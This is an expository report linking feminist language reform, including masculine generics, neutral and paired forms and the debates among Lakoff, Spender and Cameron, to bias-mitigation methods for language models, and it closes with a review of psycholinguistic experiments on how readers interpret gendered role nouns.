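# Feminist language reform and the design of bias-mitigation methods in natural language processing

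## What feminist language reform and bias mitigation are

Feminist language reform is the deliberate changing of words and grammar to avoid treating men as the default or marking gender needlessly. It became an organised effort in the 1970s, when linguists such as Robin Lakoff, along with editors, teachers and activists, argued that everyday English put women at a disadvantage. Speakers of French, German, Spanish, Swedish and many other languages have since adopted versions of it. Some of the resulting terms, such as "firefighter" for "fireman" and "Ms" as a title that doesn't show whether a woman is married, are now so common that few people notice them.

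Bias mitigation, or debiasing, is newer and more technical than feminist language reform. It belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds software for human language, such as translation systems and chatbots. Practitioners change a language model, its training text, or its output to reduce unwanted associations or unequal treatment. The word "debiased" can mislead, because *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these methods, uses it for any model that has gone through a mitigation technique, whether or not the technique worked.

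### Masculine generics

The reformers' main target is the masculine generic, a masculine word that stands for people of any or unknown gender. English examples include "mankind" and "chairman" for whoever holds the post. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) gives another, the "he" in "The reader may skip this chapter if he wishes". In French, most nouns for people follow this pattern. "Les étudiants ont participé à l'atelier" (the students took part in the workshop) uses a masculine noun even when half or more of the students are women.

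Feminine words cannot be used as broadly as masculine ones. Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023) explain in *Neutral is not fair enough* that the feminine "étudiantes" can only mean a group of women, while the masculine "étudiants" can mean a group of men, a mixed group or students whose gender the speaker does not know. In their example sentence, a teacher has thirty-four "étudiants", of whom only seven are "étudiants". This makes sense only if the first "étudiants" means all the students and the second means only the men.

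Linguists call a masculine word generic when it covers people of any gender and specific when it refers to a particular man, as "he" does in "He told reporters". Reformers object only to the generic use. The two uses look identical, which causes problems for software that replaces words automatically. *From Showgirls to Performers* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) includes a news sentence that begins "He told newsmen". The paper's first step changes "newsmen" to "reporters", which removes a masculine generic. Its second step, an automatic rewriter, changes "He" to "They", which removes the information that the speaker was a man.

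The reformers' other target is needless gender marking, which occurs mostly in role nouns, the nouns for a person's job or role. "Male nurse" and "girl boss" mark the person as an exception, and "showgirl" specifies a gender for a job that "performer" describes just as well.

### Neutralisation and feminisation

Reformers have two main ways to replace a masculine generic, which *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (Sczesny, Formanowicz and Moser, 2016) describes for a range of languages. Neutralisation replaces the gendered word with an unmarked one, such as "policeman" with "police officer", "chairman" with "chairperson", or "he" with "they". Feminisation makes women visible by naming them, usually alongside men. French "étudiantes et étudiants" is a typical example, and English "he or she" is a more limited one.

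Whether a language favours neutral nouns or pairs of masculine and feminine nouns depends largely on its grammar. English is what Sczesny and colleagues call a natural gender language. Most of its nouns for people, such as "neighbour" and "student", carry no gender, which shows mainly in "he" and "she". The nouns that reformers object to are a minority, so a writer can replace them one at a time, and inventing a feminine form of "student" would add a gender distinction that the word does not currently make. According to Bartl and Leavy, English also favours neutral nouns because they cover people of every gender, while a pair covers only women and men.

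French and German have grammatical gender, which means that every noun belongs to a class that articles, adjectives and pronouns must match. In German "der typische Student" (the typical student), both the article and the noun are masculine, and a later pronoun will be "er" (he), so changing the noun alone achieves little. German writers can put both forms side by side, as in "Elektrikerinnen und Elektriker" (female and male electricians), or shorten the pair to "Elektriker/in". French writers can contract the pair with a raised dot, as in "un·e ministre". Both languages also have neutral options. In French, the plural "les ministres" shows no gender, and neither does "l'acrobate", because the article loses its vowel. The German noun "Fachkraft" (expert) is grammatically feminine whoever the expert is. Writers usually mix paired and neutral forms, because a text with a pair at every noun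 soon becomes hard to read.

Turkish and Finnish pronouns do not distinguish women from men, and most speakers consider a reform unnecessary, although Finnish still has job titles that end in "-mies" (man), such as "lakimies" (lawyer). Some obstacles to feminisation are linguistic rather than political. In Polish, the ending "-ka" turns the word for a male teacher into the word for a female one, but adding it to "marynarz" (sailor) produces "marynarka", which means "jacket".

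Both strategies date from a time when reformers thought mostly about women and men. Later reformers wanted words for non-binary people, who do not identify as either. Some German writers now put an asterisk, colon or underscore inside the noun, as in "Akademiker*innen", to include other genders. Other reformers coin new pronouns, called neopronouns, such as English "xe" or French "iel". Singular "they" is much older than this debate, but Renström (2025), in *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, points out that it now has two uses. It can refer to someone of unknown gender, which plays gender down, or to a particular person who has chosen it, which acknowledges a gender that "he" and "she" leave out.

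Because of this double role, a neutral word can be either respectful or insulting, depending on the sentence. Misgendering is referring to someone with words that do not match their gender, such as "he" for a woman. Degendering is using neutral words to avoid acknowledging a gender that someone wants acknowledged, such as insisting on "they" for a transgender woman who goes by "she".

Psychologists tend to write "gender-fair language", but Renström prefers "gender-inclusive", arguing that "he or she" is fair to only two genders. This report uses "gender-inclusive language" for any wording meant to include people of all genders.

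How people react to such wording depends partly on their language ideologies, which are beliefs, often tied to a social group, about which language is correct, natural or good. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) stress in *Language (Technology) is Power* that beliefs about a way of speaking easily become beliefs about the people who speak that way. For example, someone who finds "chairperson" clumsy may also have a view of the sort of person who says it.

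### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write this as p(w | context), the probability of the word w given the words before it. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, the model picks a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

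CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the training as guessing, checking and updating. In the line "Mary had a little lamb", the model starts with "Mary" and assigns probabilities to the words that might follow. The training program compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "had" a little more probable after "Mary". It then does the same for the word after "Mary had". Over an enormous body of text, these small adjustments give the model a good deal of grammar and information about the world.

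The adjustments also add up to associations with gender. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". If "he" follows such openings far more often than "she" in the training text, the adjustments raise the probability of "he" after "professor", without any programmer writing a rule that professors are men. No one labels which uses of "he" are generic, so a regulation about any professor and a news story about one professor both raise that probability. A large model uses much more context than four words, so it may learn to distinguish the two uses, but only from the text.

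The model represents each word as a list of numbers called a word embedding. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. If the numbers are read as coordinates, "raccoon" ends up nearer to "rabbit" than to "justice", in CSET's example. Directions can also have meaning, so the step from "Italy" to "Rome" may resemble the step from "France" to "Paris". By the same process, a job title that often appears near "he" and "his" can end up closer to the masculine words. Older systems used a fixed table with one embedding per word, and early debiasing methods edited that table directly.

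The long first round of training is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text to adapt the model to a task or change its behavior. Fine-tuning is attractive for bias mitigation because researchers can often afford it, while most can't afford to pretrain a large model again on better text.

### Where bias can be reduced

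Gallegos and colleagues sort mitigation methods into four stages. Two of these, training and text generation, act on the model itself, so the methods intervene in three places.

The earliest point at which a developer can intervene is the training text, which can be filtered, added to or reworded. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences with the masculine and feminine words swapped, so that a text with "he is a surgeon" also has "she is a surgeon". Gallegos and colleagues include the user's prompt in this group because it is also input to the model.

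Developers can also intervene in the model by changing its training objective, restricting which parameters training can alter, or adjusting its output probabilities as it generates text. Hard debiasing, an early method, changes the representations themselves by removing a gender direction from word embeddings. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) is a recent example of work on a model's internal units.

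The last place to intervene is the output, where a second program checks the model's text and replaces words it classifies as harmful. Gender-neutral rewriting, which replaces gendered nouns and pronouns with neutral ones, can be applied here or to training text, as in Bartl and Leavy's "newsmen" sentence. Rewriting the output corrects a document, whereas rewriting training text is meant to change what a model learns.

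### Representational and allocational harm

The purpose of this work is to reduce harm, and Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A system does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among social groups. It does representational harm when it represents a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

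A program that ranks job applications lower because the applicants are women causes allocational harm. Language reformers mostly complain about representational harm. Gallegos and colleagues give as examples the phrase "both genders", which leaves out non-binary people, and a translation system that turns the English "I am happy" into the masculine "je suis heureux" when nothing indicates that the speaker is a man. They add that defaulting to the feminine "heureuse" would be no better if the speaker's gender were still unknown.

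Authors draw the boundary slightly differently. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, treat quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some groups of users, as a third kind; Gallegos and colleagues count it as representational. One kind of harm can also contribute to another. Ziems and colleagues describe how skewed portrayals in training text may lead a model to encode assumptions about who is qualified for a job, which can affect who gets hired if an employer uses the model to select people. Blodgett and colleagues nevertheless want representational harm to count in its own right, even when no one loses a job because of it. That position fits the view of feminist language reformers, who consider being left out of the language an injury in itself.

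### The parallel, and the assumption behind it

Both fields change language, or a product made from it, to change associations. According to Blodgett and colleagues, the hope behind gender-fair wording is that more equal words for women and men will lead to more equal social standing. Bartl and Leavy argue similarly that, because a chairman and a chairwoman do the same job, a model trained on text that uses "chairperson" for both can associate the job with people of any gender.

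The reformers' two strategies even have rough counterparts among technical goals. One fairness criterion in Gallegos and colleagues' survey requires that words for different groups be equally probable in a neutral context. Applied to "he" and "she", it asks that

p(he | The professor said that) = p(she | The professor said that).

This is close to feminisation, since women appear on the same terms as men. But the equation holds whether "he" and "she" each have a probability of 0.4 or each have 0.01 and "they" takes most of the rest. A supporter of neutralisation would care a great deal about that difference, which the equation does not capture. According to *Neuron-Level Interventions*, most mitigation studies still treat gender as two categories and pay less attention to neutral forms.

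Borrowing from the reformers also assumes that effects found in people carry over to models. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, write that it remains unclear how large language models process gender-inclusive language. The effects may carry over, since models learn from text that people wrote, which contains people's associations. But they may not, because a model learns a word from the words around it. If a developer replaces every "chairman" with "chairperson" and leaves the surrounding sentences alone, the new word appears in the same contexts as the old one, including near every "he" and "his". A human reader may take "chairperson" as a signal that the writer means someone of any gender, but whether a model picks up that signal has to be tested.

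Some methods depend on the assumption more than others. When a developer rewrites a model's output, people read the result, so evidence about human readers applies directly. If the developer instead rewrites the training text, the model has to respond as the reformers hoped people would.

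## The reformers' arguments and the objections to them

Robin Lakoff helped start the academic debate about sexist language, yet she doubted that generic "he" was worth fighting over. *Language and woman's place* (1973) argued that English disadvantages women both through the style of speech that girls learn and through the words that everyone uses about women. Her evidence was mostly introspection. She examined her own speech and that of her acquaintances, added what she heard on television, and meant the work to prompt further research.

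Lakoff's most persuasive examples are pairs of words that look parallel but aren't. English speakers say "Mary is John's widow" but not "John is Mary's widower", so a woman is still identified by her husband after he dies, but not the reverse. "She's a professional" could suggest a prostitute, while "He's a professional" suggested only a man with a respectable job. Lakoff took such gaps as clues to unequal treatment outside language, and she compared a reformer who attacks only the words to a doctor who tries to cure measles by bleaching out the red.

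Lakoff had two reasons for leaving pronouns alone. Generic "he" doesn't give women a particular demeaning role, as "mistress" does. It would also be hard to change, because speakers choose nouns and verbs more or less consciously, but not pronouns. She added that a generic pronoun may be a poor guide to how a society regards women, since Iroquoian speakers use the feminine pronoun for mixed groups, yet their noun prefixes can group women with animals and things. But she was not sure of her conclusion. Many women had objected that generic "he" made them feel shut out, and she acknowledged that her training as a linguist might have dulled her perception.

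Lakoff also predicted that "Ms" would not catch on in conversation until a woman's marital status mattered less to her social standing. She reasoned that people use titles to decide how to treat someone, so they won't give up the information while they still want it. "Ms" did catch on, but women's social position changed over the same decades, so this doesn't refute her. Her precedent was the word "black", which won wide acceptance only after nearly ten years of civil rights struggle, and she hoped the new word would then help bring further social progress.

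### The history of generic "he"

Ann Bodine's historical work suggests that pronouns are easier to change than Lakoff thought. In *Androcentrism in prescriptive grammar* (1975), Bodine argues that singular "they" was widespread and accepted before prescriptive grammarians, who set rules for how people should speak and write, began to attack it. She thinks their motives were social. If she is right, reformers who want "they" are asking people to drop a rule rather than learn a new habit. She also points out that speakers of several European languages have changed their words for "you" for social reasons, so social pressure can change pronouns.

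*His, his or her, their* (2018), a post from Bridging the Unbridgeable, a research project on disputed usage, also cites Bodine for the claim that grammarians modelled English pronouns on Latin ones and would otherwise have listed singular "they" as an option from the start. This history won over some opponents of singular "they", including a self-described "reformed pedant" writing in Ms. (1985). The writer recalls having agreed with a columnist who found the usage repulsive, and credits Bodine, among others, with showing how long and respectable its past is.

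Spender's *Man Made Language* (1980) traces the history of the masculine generic further back, to 1553, when Thomas Wilson insisted that it was more natural to put the man first, as in "husband and wife". In 1646 Joshua Poole added that the male gender was the worthier one, and in 1746 John Kirkby made it a rule of grammar that the male gender was more comprehensive than the female. An 1850 Act of Parliament then made "he" legally include "she". Spender concludes that men introduced the masculine generic deliberately, to promote men.

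Her evidence supports only part of that conclusion. Poole ranked the sexes openly, but Wilson was writing about word order, and the 1850 Act's purpose, as stated in its title, was to shorten the language of Acts of Parliament. Spender knew of no influential female grammarian, but historians have since found the rule in a 1740s grammar by a woman, Ann Fisher. Bodine's narrower point, that generic "he" owes its official standing to a rule that particular people wrote and others can drop, still holds.

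### From criticism to planning

Casey Miller and Kate Swift, two American writers, turned the criticism into practical advice. Their *Handbook of Nonsexist Writing* (1980) offered writers, editors and speakers replacements for wording that Miller and Swift thought excluded or dehumanised women. An editor can use such a manual without accepting any theory about men's power, because "firefighters" is more accurate than "firemen" for a crew that includes women.

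German reformers had a harder task because German has grammatical gender. Senta Trömel-Plötz and Luise Pusch, who established feminist linguistics at the University of Konstanz in the late 1970s, brought the debate into German linguistics. In a 1980 essay whose title calls German a "men's language", Pusch proposed abolishing the feminine ending "-in" and letting the article show a person's gender. A female professor would be "die Professor" instead of "die Professorin", so her title would no longer be a man's title with something added. Pusch expected people to reject this, so as a fallback she argued for a capital I inside the noun, as in "SchülerIn" (pupil), which saves writing out "schoolgirls and schoolboys". The fallback makes women visible in the noun instead of making the noun neutral, so Pusch was willing to change strategy to suit what speakers might accept.

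Anne Pauwels, a linguist who has studied reform in Australia and elsewhere, treats it as a form of language planning, like standardising a country's spelling. Planners first identify where the language treats the sexes unequally, then propose alternatives, introduce them and evaluate the results. She also allows for deliberate disruption, such as the coinage "herstory". Lakoff had taken that word as a serious claim about etymology and refuted it, since "history" comes from the Greek "historia", not from "his". But a disruptive coinage can work without a sound etymology, because its purpose is to make people notice whose history they have been reading.

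Pauwels's last stage, evaluation, requires a standard of success. The reformers' writings contain three separate arguments, and each implies a different standard.

### Masculine generics mislead readers

One argument is that using "man" or "he" to mean everyone is inaccurate, because readers think of men and so take away a message the writer did not intend.

Spender collects sentences in which writers seem to have misled themselves. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm included "access to females" among man's vital interests, which makes sense only if "man" is male. She also quotes Miller and Swift's observation that "Man is the only primate that commits rape" sounds normal, although it applies to only half the species, while a sentence in which man "breastfeeds his young" sounds like a joke.

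Mercier, in *A Perverse Case of the Contingent A Priori* (1995), turns this contrast into a linguistic test. "Bank" has one meaning for money and another for rivers, and a speaker can use both in one sentence, saying that the bank she uses is not near a bank. If "man" likewise had one meaning for humans and another for males, a speaker should be able to say "The man who answered the door was not Peter Geach, she was Elizabeth Anscombe". Because no one would say this, Mercier concludes that the supposedly neutral "man" is not neutral.

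The test is good evidence that "man" does not easily refer to a particular woman. It is weaker evidence about general statements, such as "man must work in order to eat", where readers might still think of everyone. The argument holds only if they think mainly of men, so it depends on wording having some effect on thought, at least briefly. Spender accepts the much stronger Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, that people's language determines how they see the world, but the argument does not depend on it. If a woman skips a job advertisement because its wording made her picture a man, the wording has misled her, whatever her wider view of the world. Comprehension experiments can test whether wording affects readers in this way, and Spender already cites several from the 1970s.

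### Masculine generics demean or exclude

Another argument is that the convention is unfair whatever readers picture. Because only the masculine word can stand for everyone, men become the standard and women a departure from it. Spender calls this the rule of male-as-norm and says it sorts people into "plus male" and "minus male". Mercier adds that the rule gives women extra work, because a woman has to decide whether "man" includes her each time it appears, while a man knows it always includes him.

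Reversing the convention makes the reformers' complaint easier to see. Spender reports Miller and Swift's finding that male schoolteachers in the United States protested in the 1960s against the habit of calling a teacher "she". One told a national meeting that the usage was incorrect and improper English, and some blamed it in part for their low salaries. They wanted "he" instead, although most teachers were women. Spender herself asked a class of thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds to remove females from sentences, and both boys and girls co-operated. When she asked them to remove males, the boys protested and some walked out. This is an anecdote without controls, but it suggests that people readily recognise exclusion when it happens to them.

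Douglas Hofstadter's satire *A Person Paper on Purity in Language* argues for reform without using data. It imagines an English that treats race as real English treats gender, with words such as "chairwhite". Few readers would want a study of how people understand the word before objecting to it.

This argument needs a moral premise, that public conventions should not rank people, and an interpretive premise, that this convention ranks them. It doesn't depend on language shaping thought. Similarly, a rule that only men may use a building's front door would be insulting even if it changed nobody's opinion of women.

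A critic can attack the interpretive premise by arguing that generic "he" may have lost whatever insult it once contained, much as "goodbye" is no longer a blessing. The women who told Lakoff they felt shut out are evidence against this, but other women don't mind the word. Mercier replies that those who don't mind would lose nothing if writers stopped using it.

The argument also does not settle which reform to prefer. If the wrong lies in hiding women, feminisation corrects it. But Marilyn Frye, as summarised in PhilPapers' *Feminist Philosophy of Language*, objects that compulsory sex-marking makes sex relevant where it need not be. That objection applies to "he or she" as well as to "he", and favours neutralisation.

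### Naming is a form of power

The remaining argument is about who decides what words mean. Spender holds that a group with the authority to set names and rules can set them in its own favour. Men wrote the influential grammars, compiled most of the dictionaries and made up the Parliament of 1850, all without consulting women. New names can also give power to people who lacked it. Gloria Steinem remarked that before terms such as "sexual harassment" existed, people called these things "life". With the term, a woman can describe what happened to her in a complaint that others understand.

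Spender goes much further. She writes that men, as the dominant group, "have produced language, thought and reality", a sentence Assiter quotes at the start of her critique, *Did Man Make Language?* (1983). Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because if men's language fixed everyone's thoughts, no woman could have noticed the problem. Spender herself concedes that people can think outside that language, though with difficulty. The survival of singular "they" is also a problem for her claim. Schools and publishers opposed it for almost two centuries and failed to get rid of it. Spender even suggests that women may have kept it in use, which would mean that men never fully controlled the language.

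The argument does not require words to have any effect on thought. It needs only the historical premise that some people have had much more say than others over standard usage, and the moral premise that people deserve a say in the words that describe them. On this view, a reform with good wording can still fail if the people described had no part in choosing that wording. The same would apply to a list of replacement words that an engineer writes for a debiasing program.

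### Grammatical gender and the sex of persons

A common objection is that reformers confuse grammatical gender with people's sex. The biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Mercier quotes, wrote in 1986 that he no more thought of his readers as male than a French speaker thinks of a table as female. Time's *Sispeak*, an essay attacking the reformers, compares "chairman" to the masculine gender of the French word for "boat".

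The comparison fits English badly, because English has natural rather than grammatical gender. Spender adds that this gender is natural only for men, since women are regularly included under "he". In 1982 Dawkins himself had wished for the courage to use feminine pronouns at random, but decided that an unexpected "she" would distract readers. The feminine gender of "table" doesn't distract French speakers, so if a generic "she" distracts English readers, they are probably taking the pronoun as information about sex.

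The objection is stronger for French and German, where a noun such as the German "Fachkraft" ("skilled worker") has the same grammatical gender whoever it refers to. But the choice between the French "étudiant" and "étudiante" depends on the student's gender, unlike the grammatical gender of a word such as "table". Grammatical gender alone therefore doesn't settle the dispute, and the answer may vary by type of noun.

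### Triviality, coercion and inherited language

Critics have called the reforms both trivial and destructive. The two charges are compatible, since someone could reasonably think that the reforms bring a small benefit and do great harm. The philosopher Michael Dummett, Mercier's other opponent, wanted "far firmer grounds" before anyone damaged the language inherited from earlier generations. He feared that if "man" stopped meaning everyone, later readers would misunderstand "God made man in his own image".

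Mercier replies that the ambiguity is much older than feminism. In Old English, "mann" meant a human being and "wer" meant a male one. When "wer" died out, "man" took on its meaning too, and English gained no new word that meant only "human being". Translators could now use "human" where the Latin has "homo", and editors could add a footnote to older versions. She also observes that no one founded a movement to save the British sense of "presently" (soon) from the American one (now), and she suspects that people who defend "man" so passionately have deeper concerns than clarity.

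As for coercion, Spender answers the charge of "tampering" with the language by pointing out that grammarians tampered with it first. This rebuts the idea that reformers are disturbing something natural, but it doesn't satisfy a critic who dislikes every imposed rule, old or new. For that critic, much depends on how a reform is introduced, since a writer can ignore a handbook's advice, while an employer's style rules may carry penalties. Time's essay does not draw this distinction. It compares the new coinages to the slang of Anthony Burgess's violent novel *A Clockwork Orange*, which seems exaggerated for a word like "chairperson".

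### Changed words and unchanged attitudes

The same essay asks whether it is progress if a cannibal eats with a knife and fork. Lakoff, who was more sympathetic to reform, made a similar point with her measles comparison. She thought social change produces language change, and that any influence in the other direction is slow and indirect, and depends on society already being receptive.

Spender accepts part of this objection. She says that criticising ideas about male superiority does not raise women's wages or remove men from influential positions, but that power also depends on people finding it reasonable, and criticism makes that harder. She and Lakoff disagree mainly about how much language contributes to social change and whether it can lead that change. The objection is strongest against reformers who promise that new words will bring equality. It barely weakens the argument from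 exclusion, because wording that excludes women is worth changing even if people's opinions stay the same.

Deborah Cameron, a linguist and feminist, raised a more fundamental difficulty. Her *Debate on Sexist Language* (1984) responded to the dispute that Assiter's critique of Spender had opened. In her work of the 1980s, she argued that no group can own the meanings of words, because those meanings aren't fixed. Speakers and listeners work out what a word means as they use it, from the situation and their assumptions about each other. Men therefore cannot have fixed the meanings of English words for everyone, as Spender claimed they had, and feminists cannot fix them by decree either. A committee can put "chairperson" in a style guide, but it can't stop people from using the word only for women and keeping "chairman" for men, a pattern that the linguists Susan Ehrlich and Ruth King discuss.

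Cameron's account also gives a reason to doubt that putting "chairperson" into otherwise unchanged training sentences will alter much in a language model.

In *Verbal Hygiene* (1995), Deborah Cameron argued that reform still has an effect, because introducing a new word changes how people hear the old one. While "chairman" was the only option, using it revealed nothing about the speaker. Once "chairperson" became available, listeners could hear either word as taking a side. Reformers can therefore stop "chairman" from passing as neutral, even though they can't control how people understand "chairperson".

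### What argument cannot settle

Antony (2007), a philosopher writing on a public question-and-answer site, found it plausible that non-inclusive wording encourages sexist thought, but called this an empirical issue. She cited research by the psychologist Lera Boroditsky suggesting that a noun's grammatical gender affects the properties people attribute to the thing it names, and contrary evidence from another psychologist, Lila Gleitman.

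The argument that masculine generics mislead would fail if experiments found that readers of "he" think of women as readily as of men. That result would not refute the argument from exclusion, which raises other factual questions, such as how many people feel excluded, by which words, and whether the proposed replacements make them feel any better. Cameron's criticism raises the further question of what speakers did with the new words, which only records of usage can answer. Answering all these questions would still leave a moral disagreement about how much inconvenience the majority should accept for the sake of people the old words leave out.

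## Experiments on how readers understand masculine generics

Readers of generic "he" think of women far less readily than of men, even when they know the rule that makes it cover everyone. In 1984 Hyde asked American schoolchildren and college students to write a story about a character introduced with a line such as "When a kid goes to school, he often feels excited". *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) reports that only 21% of the college students' stories and 7% of the younger children's were about a girl or woman. If "he" had worked as a generic, about half should have been. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the college students' result, because 84% of them could state it, compared with 28% of first graders.

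Hyde's percentages don't show how much of the imbalance comes from the pronoun, since people might write mostly about boys whatever the wording. Measuring the pronoun's effect requires varying the wording, as Gastil did in 1990 with "he", "he/she" and "they". *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) cites Gastil's work and an earlier study by Moulton and colleagues (1978) as evidence that English speakers largely associate generic "he" and "his" with men.

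### Judging whether a sentence fits

In French and German the dispute is mainly about nouns, which, unlike "he", can suggest men for reasons other than grammar. Someone who pictures men on reading "les ingénieurs" (the engineers) may be responding to the masculine form, or may know that most engineers are men. Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008), in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

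They chose 36 role nouns from a questionnaire in which speakers of English, French and German had estimated the share of men in 126 roles. Twelve were for roles that people associate with men, such as spies and engineers, twelve for roles associated with women, such as beauticians and nurses, and twelve for roles in between, such as neighbours and swimmers.

University students then read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second was a sensible continuation of the first. The first sentence introduced a group, as in "The social workers were walking through the station". The second mentioned some women or some men, as in "Since sunny weather was forecast several of the women weren't wearing a coat". A student who takes the noun to cover everyone can easily accept that some of the group are women, while one who has pictured a group of men will hesitate or say no. The sentences were the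 same in all three languages, except that the French and German nouns were masculine plurals and the English ones had no gender.

English readers followed their stereotypes, accepting women more often after "beauticians" and men more often after "engineers", and showed no preference when the role was neutral. French and German readers accepted men more often than women after all three groups of nouns, including the group with "Kosmetiker" (beauticians), even though German speakers had estimated that only 11% of beauticians are men.

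The result for jobs associated with women may exaggerate the effect in German. The list used "Krankenpfleger" for nurses, but German speakers have long called a female nurse "Krankenschwester", so a reader could reasonably take "Krankenpfleger" to mean male nurses. This doubt doesn't apply to nouns such as "Nachbarn" (neighbours), which have no equivalent of "Krankenschwester" and belong to a group that also produced a male bias.

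*The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, a follow-up by Garnham and colleagues, added a plural pronoun to the task. The French masculine "ils" (they) did not strengthen the male bias. The German "sie" (they) weakened it, apparently because it looks the same as the German word for "she". Readers seem to pick up gender from a word's form even when that form doesn't indicate the gender of the people in the sentence.

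*Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures* (2025) suggests that readers come to associate masculine nouns more strongly with men because these nouns always cover men but only sometimes cover women. Readers can correct this first impression by thinking about it, but they tend not to make the effort unless the text stops making sense. On this account, the bias comes from experience with words, much as a language model's associations do.

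*Even children see a masculine world* (Horizons, 2019) reports that children tend to take masculine plurals to mean men before they learn any grammar at school. Gygax's team tested 52 kindergarten children aged three to five in Geneva and Lausanne, and found that the tendency was stronger among the girls. Schools in French-speaking Switzerland teach seven- and eight-year-olds that masculine nouns usually name men and male animals, and introduce the generic use only at ten or eleven.

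### Naming famous people

Participants in a continuation experiment may guess what it is about if they keep reading about "the women" and "the men". Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun (2001) avoided this by telling 90 German speakers that the study tested their knowledge of the media. *Social Effects of the Generic Masculine*, by Degollado-Cohen, Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues, reports that each person had to name three athletes, three singers, three politicians and three television hosts. Some questionnaires used the masculine plural, some used pairs such as "Politikerinnen und Politiker", and others used the capital I that Pusch had favoured, as in "PolitikerInnen".

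People named more women in response to the pairs and the capital I than to the masculine generic. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, but there were so few participants that the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.14 (very small) to 1.04 (large).

Brohmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in twelve laboratories in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. The team included Stahlberg and Sczesny, but it fixed its hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any data. Among the 1,479 people who saw one of the three original wordings, the average number of women in a list of twelve was 2.5 after the masculine, 3.6 after pairs and 5.5 after the capital I. The overall difference was 0.84 standard deviations, larger than in 2001, and went in the same direction in every laboratory.

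The team also added two categories (writers and actors) and two wordings. One wording used the gender star, and the other was neutral and avoided role nouns, for example by asking for "three persons in the domain of politics". The table sums the category averages for all 2,697 participants, each of whom could name up to 18 people.

| Wording | German form or English equivalent | Women named by men | Women named by women |
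| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine | Politiker | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Neutral | persons in the domain of politics | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Pair | Politikerinnen und Politiker | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Gender star | Politiker*innen | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Capital I | PolitikerInnen | 6.9 | 9.3 |

Participants named the fewest women when the question used the masculine, as reformers would expect, but they named only slightly more when it was neutral. Most of the imbalance was therefore present without any masculine noun. Participants thought men were more prominent than women in every category except singers, so they mostly thought of men when the question didn't mention women. The paired and starred forms did more than remove the distortion caused by the masculine, because they led participants to name more women than the neutral question did.

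The small gap between the masculine and neutral wordings may come from a minority of readers. Of the people who saw the masculine wording, 12% named no women, and most participants who listed only men said they had understood the question as asking for men. When Brohmer and colleagues excluded everyone who had taken a wording to mean only one gender, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this is weak evidence against the reformers, because their complaint is that people take masculine nouns to mean men.

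The capital I led some readers to leave out men. Forty people, or 8% of those who saw it, named only women, and most people with all-female lists said they thought the question asked for women. "PolitikerInnen" differs from the feminine "Politikerinnen" only in its capital I. Even without these readers, the capital I led people to name the most women.

Whether the capital-I form produced too many women's names depends on the purpose of the reform. About half of the names in the capital-I group were women's, which is a success if the aim is for readers to think of women and men equally. If the aim is an accurate picture of who is prominent in each field, that share was too high, at least by the participants' own estimates. The argument that masculine generics mislead readers implies the second standard, so anyone who relies on it has less reason to prefer the capital I.

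People who liked gender-inclusive language named slightly more women, as did people on the political left. But Brohmer and colleagues found no evidence that the wording had a larger effect on them than on anyone else. They had chosen the sample size to detect the main effect, so they might have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is encouraging for reformers because it suggests a form doesn't have to be popular with readers to affect them.

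### Neutral and paired forms

The neutral request in that experiment was quite different from the neutral nouns that style guides recommend, and direct comparisons of neutral nouns with pairs have produced conflicting results. In another experiment from 2001, Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun asked 50 men and 46 women for their favourite musicians, painters and heroes of fiction, history and real life. Neutral phrases, such as a "heroic character" in a novel, prompted participants to name women as effectively as pairs did.

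Spinelli and colleagues found an advantage for pairs in French. They chose 22 nouns that show no gender, such as "l'acrobate", for roles that students had rated as roughly gender-balanced. Participants read a sentence such as "L'élève commençait à réviser" (the student began to study), then one beginning with "il" (he) or "elle" (she), and decided as fast as possible whether the second followed sensibly from the first.

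Although nothing in the first sentence suggested a man, the 47 participants accepted a continuation with "il" faster than one with "elle", in about 1.47 seconds compared with 1.59. They also accepted "il" more often (91% of the time, compared with 84% for "elle"). A second experiment, with 70 new participants, compared this neutral wording with the contracted pair "un·e élève". Participants took 181 milliseconds longer to accept "elle" than "il" after the neutral wording, but only 21 milliseconds longer after the pair.

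The evidence for pairs here comes from how quickly participants responded. Their yes-or-no answers also became more even, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the two experiments, 108 of the 117 participants were women studying psychology. Spinelli and colleagues think such a group is probably less prone to male bias than the general population, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

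They suggest two reasons why a neutral noun might still bring a man to mind. First, French speakers usually put a masculine article before such a noun when they use it generically, as in "un enfant" (a child), so readers have seen the word more often as a masculine. Second, people often use neutral words when they mean men. For example, an anthropologist wrote that an entire village had left in canoes, "leaving us alone with the women and children".

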